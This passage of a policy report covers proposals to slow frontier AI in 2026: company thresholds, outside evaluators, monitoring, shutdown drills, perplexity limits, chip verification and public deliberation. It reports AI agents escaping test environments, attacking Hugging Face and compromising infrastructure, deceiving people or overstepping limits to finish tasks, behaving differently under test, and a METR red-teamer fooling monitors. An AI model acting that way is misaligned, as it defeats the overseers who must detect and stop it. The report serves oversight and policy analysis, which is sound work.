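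The companies say that none of them can slow down for long alone. A joint slowdown may be illegal without the government's help, and the president calls the danger a hoax. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful companies control its safety, so his disagreement with Amodei is largely about who should make the agreement.

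## Technical guardrails: what is proposed and how existing ones have held up

An agreement to slow AI development, whoever makes it, will hold only if people can see what an AI system is doing, stop it, and check that a rival has stopped too. Guardrails are the technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system within set limits or stop it. A guardrail is robust if it still works when a capable agent tries to get around it or a company would lose money by complying.

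| Guardrail | What it does | What it needs to be robust |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Triggers a safeguard when a model reaches a stated ability | Outsiders can tell when a model has reached the threshold, and the company can't quietly move it |
| Outside testing | Lets independent people examine models and safeguards | Testers see the strongest internal models and can publish bad news |
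| Monitoring and isolation | Watches agents and limits what they can reach | It covers every run and works against an agent that tries to evade it |
| Shutdown | Stops a system | It reaches every copy quickly, without the system's cooperation |
| Limit on ability or compute | Stops development at a set point | The measure tracks what makes AI dangerous, and rivals can check each other |

### Company frameworks and their thresholds

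OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for skill at breaking into computer systems. On 7 August 2026, preliminary evidence suggested that the company's model Astra might have reached it. OpenAI then restricted where Astra could run and required monitoring whenever the model used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The framework worked much as intended here, because the company acted on early evidence, before releasing the model and to its own disadvantage.

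The July pause came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and no threshold prompted it. OpenAI has since written that it needs a broader approach than the current framework.

Anthropic's experience shows that a threshold is hard to apply when the quantity it limits is uncertain. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, the threshold in its policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, and Anthropic was measuring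 a result that it would also have to act on.

While OpenAI was slowing down in August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differ, but outsiders had no common standard for judging whether they were.

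### Testing by outsiders

Testers have often examined a model just before its public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that this is not enough, because a company's own use of an unreleased model also carries risks. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since the agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment.

Anthropic now gives some outside evaluators earlier access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how, in October, the company began giving a METR team access like an employee's. METR will publish its results. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It says that evaluators need expertise and should hold no shares in the company they examine. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent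 auditors or evaluators.

Giving an outside evaluator access to evidence does not mean the public can read it. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's October assessment have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone.

The tests are also limited because they can only sample the situations a model might face, and because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a great deal about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model to behave better when it is being watched. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

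A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. They fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on an essay by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan cautions that the trend is harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested. Such tests are stronger evidence of which model behaves better than of whether either is safe.

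### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The widest outside check so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how the companies used those models. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

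It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

The finding about ability rests partly on agents' uneven skills. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which a hidden operation requires. "Motive" here mostly means a strong tendency to complete the task by whatever means are available. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

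A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's existing monitors by spending weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost at once. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR judged that they would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

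That reassurance depends on models continuing to reason in writing that a monitor can read, and the newer evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning internally, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. He still thinks monitors can catch specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with an evaluation, if companies strengthen the monitoring models as the monitored ones grow.

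The report is also the best evidence about shutdown. To shut a system down dependably, a company has to know where every copy is running, be able to cut them all off, and have somebody on duty with the authority to do it. METR's finding covers agents on the companies' own computers in early 2026. It does not cover copies whose weights someone else has downloaded or stolen, which no company can switch off. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

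A bill in the United States Senate would require a shutdown capability. The requirement would mean little without a test, such as an unannounced drill in which staff have to stop every copy of a model within a fixed time.

### The incidents of 2026

Isolation was the first guardrail to fail. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents compromised some of the company's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers later found agents had built their own message board. Anthropic and Meta separately reported that agents had escaped from closed environments during internal testing.

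The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cybersecurity tests. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing how often each company's models misbehave would also require the number of test runs for each model.

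The companies' disclosures have the same weakness, since outsiders don't know what went undetected or unreported. But they show that isolation failed at three of the four companies METR studied, so isolation alone is not enough.

Before the summer, OpenAI also did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. It concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for each fragment of text it produces, then pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.

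OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent several times faster than a person could do most of a day's work before the pause. The pause also depends on people following the rule.

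The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. A rival that skipped monitoring could gain an advantage by putting that compute into research.

### What OpenAI's pause did to its computing

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the software service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. Most of the Astra computing that continued during the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was used to test the new security measures.

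In the week after the August restriction, Astra's compute fell by 59.2%, but compute for OpenAI's other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

A 17.2% rise can offset that much only if the other models were already using about three times as much compute as Astra. If the workloads used 100 units of compute in total before the restriction, Astra's use would have fallen from about 25 units to 10 while the other models' use rose from about 75 to 87, so the total would have fallen by only 2%.

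The 2% is therefore a better guide than the 59.2% to how much OpenAI slowed its research computing. Some of what researchers learned about training methods from the other models probably applies to Astra too, so the restriction may have delayed Astra by less than its own figures suggest. The added compute may also have gone to useful safety work, but OpenAI has not said how much of it did. The data cover only one week of reinforcement learning.

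The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this was the result at a company that wanted the restriction to work. A company that resented a rule would have at least as much reason to move its chips to whatever the rule didn't cover. A slowdown that applies only to particular models is therefore likely to shift chips to other work, and one meant to slow research as a whole has to cover how those chips are used. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions of pace should extend to how companies use the compute that new controls free up.

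### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a limit that would apply to a model's general ability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester takes a passage, has the model predict each fragment from the ones before, and notes the probability p that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. For a passage of N fragments,

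log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gives the right next word an average probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The average is geometric, so a probability of 1/2 for one word and 1/32 for the next also gives 8. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would score 1.

PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next fragment of text an average probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

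Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, says the first milestone should concern how well people can monitor a model. Neither document sets a number or a date.

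A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because a better algorithm lowers perplexity even if compute stays the same. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI were based on the assumption that more pre-training was the route to greater ability, just as companies were turning to other methods. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. A limit set at that level would have missed most of them.

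Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls the measure an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. His figures for OpenAI's models show how large this omission is.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index |
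|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also expects a limit on pre-training alone to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards there can teach an agent to chase its score or pursue goals nobody intended, so the limit might make models less safe.

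Companies could also game the measure. Log-perplexity is an average per fragment, and each company cuts text up in its own way. A model that scores 0.8 on four-character fragments would score 1.0 on five-character fragments with the same quality of prediction, a difference as large as all the progress since GPT-3.5. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring per byte instead. Microsoft has already shown that a fair comparison is possible. It ran its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test text, cut up in the same way, and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

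Pachocki concedes much of this. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses he names, including that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and that companies are hard to compare. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable, and that small gains near that minimum would mean larger improvements in ability.

Kaplan's examples come from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pre-training had barely changed. thezvi reads the published graph as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and a large improvement since GPT-5.3, so the measure may have tracked recent progress better. It could stop tracking progress again whenever companies find a new way to improve a finished base model.

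The two proposals are closer than the exchange suggests. OpenAI wants perplexity used "alongside other evaluations". Kaplan wants benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to build its successor. The delay would apply to the step that drives recursive self-improvement, which neither benchmark scores nor perplexity scores control directly. Perplexity has the advantage that it can be measured during pre-training, before anyone has turned the model into an agent. No company has yet worked under either kind of limit, so the evidence can show how well the measures track ability but not whether a limit would hold.

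### Checking that a rival has slowed down

A company's public statements are a weak basis for trust. thezvi notes that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic did later delay a training run, but rivals had no inside access to confirm that it had stopped.

On 3 September five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked the companies to close this gap. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The legislators want it immediately because they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, though they do not see it as a substitute for legislation.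 Their one-page statement does not specify the limit or who would check it. Two weeks later, subscribers sued four companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, so the companies now have a legal reason to hesitate.

The most developed tool for verifying a joint slowdown is evaluators with the same access as employees. They can read training plans and computing records and ask staff to explain them. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can reach a conclusion the company had not published. Evaluators would need similar access at every participating company, along with permission to report a breach, which is much harder for a company to grant than permission to report a risk.

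How far checks must reach beyond America depends partly on how Chinese companies would respond. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, methods and leaks. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that America could limit its companies' compute or their use of AI in research and lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it. If so, checks inside American companies would be enough. The estimate involves a good deal of guesswork, and the argument weakens as Chinese companies rely more on their own research.

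A halt lasting years would need checks in every country. Scher and colleagues propose checks based on chips, because a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Their proposed coalition would find existing chips through company reports, sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would stay at those sites to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could make this check on the chip.

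An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision often used for training. At half that rate, the 16 that the treaty allows would take about two weeks to reach 10²² calculations, where the treaty starts to require approval, and four years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training. A hidden cluster of the permitted size could therefore do small runs without approval, but it could not finish a banned one in any useful time unless its owner combined many such clusters.

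Scher and colleagues think the scheme would be technically sufficient today, but they warn that chips might spread too widely to track and that inspections could leak secrets. The ban on algorithm research is harder to check than the ban on large training runs, since a few people can develop an idea on a small cluster that no inspector would visit. The plan draws on governments' long experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research, but no government has yet tried to monitor AI chips this way.

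## The argument for a public say in the pace, and the objections

Evaluators inside the companies and inspectors at data centres could check whether developers respect a limit, but somebody has to set the limit first. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, and called on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to steer it. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Sixteen Nobel laureates signed it at the launch, and Lichtenberg (2026) adds that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic did too.

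The political theorist Hélène Landemore asked in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, who the "we" is. She notes that the statement mentions society once, as a beneficiary, and gives it no part in the work. She likewise thinks *AI 2027* treats the public as people for elites to protect. But "policymakers" includes elected representatives, so the signers left the public out less completely than she suggests. Landemore also has a professional stake in the answer, because she designs citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot study an issue and make recommendations.

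OpenAI wrote in September that AGI "must be democratically governed", and that the decision on whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". Under the same document, OpenAI's own staff judge when a risk is unacceptable and when to slow down. OpenAI also wants an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. This organisation would coordinate the leading AI projects, but that alone would not give voters any influence over them.

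A public say is any arrangement that lets people outside companies and governments influence a decision, from an opinion poll to a binding vote. Several separate arguments support having one, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

### People who bear the risk

The argument for a public say has two premises. The first is that frontier AI might kill or badly harm people who had no part in building it. The second is that it is wrong to impose a grave risk on people without giving them a say in whether to accept it. If both are true, the people at risk should help decide how fast companies build it.

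Many experts accept the claim about danger. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports an MIT survey of 272 experts, who thought 18 of 24 categories of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilization-scale" harm. A single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so some of the 18 categories may threaten property more than lives.

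In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin examines the old moral principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He points out that nobody can tell who is affected until the decision is made, because different choices affect different people. A consistent version of the principle therefore has to include everyone whom any available option might affect, and Goodin accepts that this would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. That result is absurd for a parking rule but much less absurd for superintelligence, which could affect every living person.

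*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) proposes a narrower test for choosing who takes part, based partly on how badly a project could harm a person's interests. Groups that can represent defendants should take part when a court uses AI to predict whether those awaiting trial will commit crimes, and patients should take part when a hospital uses it to diagnose cancer. By this standard too, the pace of frontier AI concerns everyone.

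*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues for asking permission beforehand because insurers and courts can compensate the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but nobody could compensate anyone for extinction.

Permission can't mean that each person has to agree, since one refusal among eight billion would stop development. The decision has to be collective, and some people will bear a risk they voted against. The argument also doesn't favour going slowly, because a patient who dies of a disease that faster AI would have cured is affected too, and has the same claim to be heard.

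### People who profit from speed

Judges withdraw from cases in which they own shares in one of the parties. By the same rule, companies that earn more by moving fast should not decide alone how fast is safe. Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly listed at least $518 billion in computing commitments over the coming decade. The company could not cancel about 80% of these, so it would owe more than $400 billion even if it paused. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI but gain much less than company staff from going faster. She expects that involving them would lead to a different balance between safety and speed.

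This argument is a reason not to let the companies decide alone, but it supports an independent regulator or a court as much as it supports the public. The public also has its own interests. The subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown agreement wanted the better models they were paying for. Not all company staff want speed, either. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, citing Axios, reports that some insiders want new training to stop and that employees fear their leaders will put profit before safety.

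### How much risk for how much benefit

Claudia Chwalisz of the organisation DemocracyNext argues that experts can tell people what is possible, but people can work out what is desirable only through public deliberation. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises the speech in which she made this argument.

In Charles Jones's calculations, the largest risk worth taking for faster growth ranged from 1.9% to 35%, depending only on how much people value extra money. No test of an AI system could show which figure to use. Economists can estimate it from people's behavior, but that means measuring the public's values.

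Companies already propose answers to such questions. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. Under the bill, the federal government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developers' control. There is no reason in computer science to choose 50 people over five or 500.

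*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists defining acceptable risk as an unsolved problem, and includes affected members of the public among those who should work on it. It also lists the problem of how to trade competing objectives against each other when the effects are uncertain and hard to measure, but there it names only developers' teams, researchers and risk specialists. The omission is odd, because trading off objectives depends on values at least as much as defining acceptable risk does.

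However, facts and values are hard to separate in practice. One person who puts the risk of extinction at 2% and another who puts it at 90% could share every value and still disagree about the pace. The argument supports the public's claim to decide how much benefit justifies a given risk, but having that claim doesn't make the public any better at estimating the risk.

### What a varied group adds

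Suppose three specialists estimate a quantity whose true value is 8, and answer 2, 3 and 4. Their average is 3, which is too low by 5. An outsider then guesses 16, a worse answer than any of theirs. The average of all four is 6.25, too low by only 1.75. The outsider helps because they err in the opposite direction from the specialists. If the outsider had guessed 0, which is just as far from the truth, the average would have fallen to 2.25, which is worse than the specialists' average.

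Landemore defended democracy in general on similar grounds in *Democratic Reason* (2012), drawing on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about varied groups of problem-solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem does not support the conclusions people draw from it.

AI researchers often have similar training and the same employers, so they may well make the same mistakes. But in the forecasts that Todd scored, the public underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did, so including the public's forecasts would have made the average worse. Ordinary people are more likely to improve a judgement about something they know first-hand, such as what happens to a town when its main employer closes, or how a hospital ward copes when a machine gives the wrong advice.

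### Decisions that last

A slowdown would have to survive elections, lobbying and news of delayed cures. People may put up with a decision they opposed if they think the procedure was fair. Landemore argues that people act on a story when they "had a hand in writing" it. She wants a global constitution for AI that would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the declaration, but governments invoke it and campaigners cite it against them.

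She concedes that many of its signatories violate it daily. It also took decades to gain its influence, but AI companies may make the important decisions within a few years. Durability isn't always a virtue, since a popular decision to race would last just as well. New evidence about AI arrives every month, so a lasting rule would need fixed dates for review.

### Whether the public knows enough

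The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to suffer high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently or in bad faith. A jury that ignores the evidence wrongs the defendant even if its verdict is correct. Brennan thinks most voters resemble such a jury. They know little about politics and have little reason to learn, because one vote almost never changes a result.

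In a small assembly, by contrast, a member has one vote in a hundred, hears evidence over several weekends and receives a fee, so they have good reason to listen carefully. Brennan doubts that discussion reliably improves people's judgement, and nobody can assume that it does in a given case. But his standard applies to everyone with power over others, including company boards, whose technical knowledge doesn't make them especially competent to decide how much risk strangers should bear.

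Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that small assemblies ask all other citizens to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Studying the issue makes this worse, because after weeks of evidence the members no longer think as the public does and may reach conclusions that most people would reject. Lafont would rather use assemblies to start a wider public debate than to make policy.

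Brennan's and Lafont's objections are hard to meet together, because a small, well-informed body meets only Brennan's and a mass vote meets only Lafont's. Landemore's plan, which starts with a quick online consultation and ends with assemblies and referendums, tries to meet both. A referendum would still raise Brennan's objection unless the debate had reached most voters first.

### Too slow to matter

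AI may move too fast for the public to have a say in its pace. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a small panel of experts on European AI policy rated how likely it is that AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Their average rating was 4.18 out of 5, where 4 means "likely".

Speed matters most in an emergency. In the blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) suggests that an assembly should set the limits of emergency action in advance, so that officials can act within hours without exceeding what the public has agreed to. Six months of deliberation is then no obstacle, provided it starts before the emergency.

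Landemore's answer is to have AI do much of the work. She proposes that the companies use their own chatbots, which reach about a billion people each, to ask users what AI should do and should never do. This would be very fast, but it would rely on the companies that the public is supposed to be judging. She also cites an Economist investigation that found that many of the 25 models it tested expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. Such a model could distort people's answers when summarizing them.

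*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours the idea but accepts that the evidence covers parts of the process in carefully designed settings and does not yet show reliable performance elsewhere. The output is also difficult to judge. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) points out that people know much better how to evaluate a translation than how to judge whether a summary of a political debate does justice to every opinion.

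### Rivals and other people's countries

If Americans voted to slow down, China could carry on. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" acknowledged that such competition puts pressure on every company and country (thezvi reproduces the full text). But voters could approve a slowdown that begins only when inspectors confirm that rivals have slowed too, which would be much less dangerous for their country than slowing alone.

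Public debate could also change how governments see the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead rival states to a moratorium on superintelligence, because governments act on how dangerous they think uncontrolled AI is, and their concern is growing. It concedes that greater concern does not necessarily change policy. Nobody knows whether Beijing would allow an open debate whose outcome it did not control.

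A vote in one country raises a problem of fairness even if rivals cooperate. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and on Goodin's principle they have no right to decide for the other 96%. The present arrangement, in which a few companies decide for everyone, is worse by the same standard, but that is a weak defence of a national vote. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) argues that the power to shape AI lies at the global level and that national regulation comes too late. Patel and Wilson want a global assembly and are working to establish one.

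Chwalisz, by contrast, thinks the most practical governance is local. She counts more than 150 examples, including cities that assess the effects of their own algorithms. Both views can be right about different decisions, since a city can decide whether its schools use facial recognition but not when a company in San Francisco starts its next training run.

### What elected governments already do

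Voters already elect legislators to make such decisions. Unlike members of an assembly, legislators can pass laws and compel companies to testify, and voters can remove them at the next election. This is a strong reason for assemblies to advise legislatures rather than replace them.

A weaker objection is that elections already give the public enough say. People choose a president for many reasons at once, so the result is poor evidence of what they want for AI. President Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". If OpenAI meets its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the decision to build it will have been made before the next American presidential election, in November of that year.

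Consultation can also be merely for show. Chwalisz finds three faults in the exercises AI companies have run: the companies set the agenda and often leave out the key questions, nothing obliges them to act on the results, and the methods fall short of established standards, for instance by excluding people who know nothing about AI. She asks whether such exercises could ever be real oversight or are only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its 2023 programme for public input, thinks the programme fell far short of what the company's reach would allow.

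The remedy is for someone other than the company to choose the questions, and for whoever has the power to decide to commit in advance to adopting each recommendation or explaining publicly why not. Landemore wants governments and the United Nations to provide official standing, money and the commitment to act.

### Which decisions suit a lay body

Xiyue separates the tasks that people tend to lump together as AI governance. The table follows that division and adds two entries on testing.

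| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is for, and how much risk is acceptable | A lay body | It depends on values, and slow discussion does no harm |
| What a company must show before it goes on | A lay body sets the standard; specialists design the tests | It depends on values and on technical skill |
| Whether a test is sound | Specialists | It takes training to see how a test can mislead |
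| What caused an incident | Specialists | The work is urgent, and some of the information could be dangerous |
| How to respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits a lay body helped to set | They must act fast but need public authority |
| Whether officials and companies acted properly | A lay body, afterwards | It compares their conduct with agreed norms |

Anthropic's bill shows how the two kinds of work fit together. Specialists would have to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A lay body could decide whether the threshold should be 50 victims, and whether the government should have to wait until the danger is imminent. It could also decide how likely the harm must be, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 50 people is very different from an even chance. Truthout's account of the bill leaves the required likelihood open.

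Some technical questions also involve value judgments. A strict version of a safety test might miss one dangerous model in 100 but wrongly stop one harmless model in three, while a lenient version might miss one dangerous model in ten but wrongly stop only one harmless model in 50. Specialists can estimate those error rates, but the choice between the tests depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one. A lay body can judge that once somebody has explained the numbers.

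### What the public would need to know

A lay body setting conditions would need estimates of the dangers and benefits that show where experts disagree. It would also need a record of what AI systems have already done and the companies' plans for the next ones. OpenAI says the law should require companies, including itself, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Companies currently withhold much of this information. Anthropic says some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It relies on outside evaluators to report on what it can't publish.

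In October 2026 METR published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it asks developers to let evaluators interview staff in private, allow timely publication of the assessments, and be open about what evaluators could not see and what the company redacted. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* describes an earlier proposal, from June 2025, in which METR wanted companies to share more about training and about the abilities of unreleased models. METR suggested that some details could go only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. It acknowledged that rivals might learn too much and that companies might avoid looking for risks they would then have to report.

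The October proposal is a useful standard for comparing the agreements companies have since signed. Six METR employees now work with Anthropic's internal systems, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risk, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. Those terms come close to what METR asked for.

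OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-level access. Apollo Research, another of the four, may not publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm a point. This rule weakens private interviews, which are most valuable when staff know something the company would rather not confirm. Representative Greg Casar wants the public to hear directly from worried employees.

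Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. She considers the companies' safety claims still too vague to verify, and readers who can see the evidence can judge the evaluators too. Few members of the public would read a hundred pages of test results, but journalists, outside scientists and the experts who brief an assembly would, and they could tell the assembly where the evaluators might be wrong.

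The most radical version is in *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, under the plan, everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could see, including training code. Each side could then object to research it found dangerous. This openness would also give the methods to criminals and to any country outside the deal, so the plan could work only if the deal controlled the chips needed to use them.

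Short of that, a lay body could see sensitive evidence in confidence, as some juries do. Everyone else would then have to accept its conclusion without seeing the reasons, which is the deference Lafont objects to.

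## What opinion polls say about the pace of AI

Opinion polls are the weakest way for the public to have a say, because nobody has to act on the results. But polls reach far more people than an assembly can, and pollsters have asked about the pace of AI in many different ways since 2023. Comparing these polls shows which answers depend on the wording.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast".

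In February, before the summer's incidents, 63% of Americans already said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 adults (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The share saying "too fast" is almost the same in both polls, so the people who told Pew they were not sure would probably have said "about right" if pressed.

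The share of Americans who say AI is moving "too fast" seems to have grown since 2023, when it was 49%, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In that survey, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% wanted it faster. Different organisations ran these surveys, so the 14-point rise is only approximate. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist that ended on 1 June 2026, majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said "too quickly", while 1% of Americans said "too slowly".

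### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

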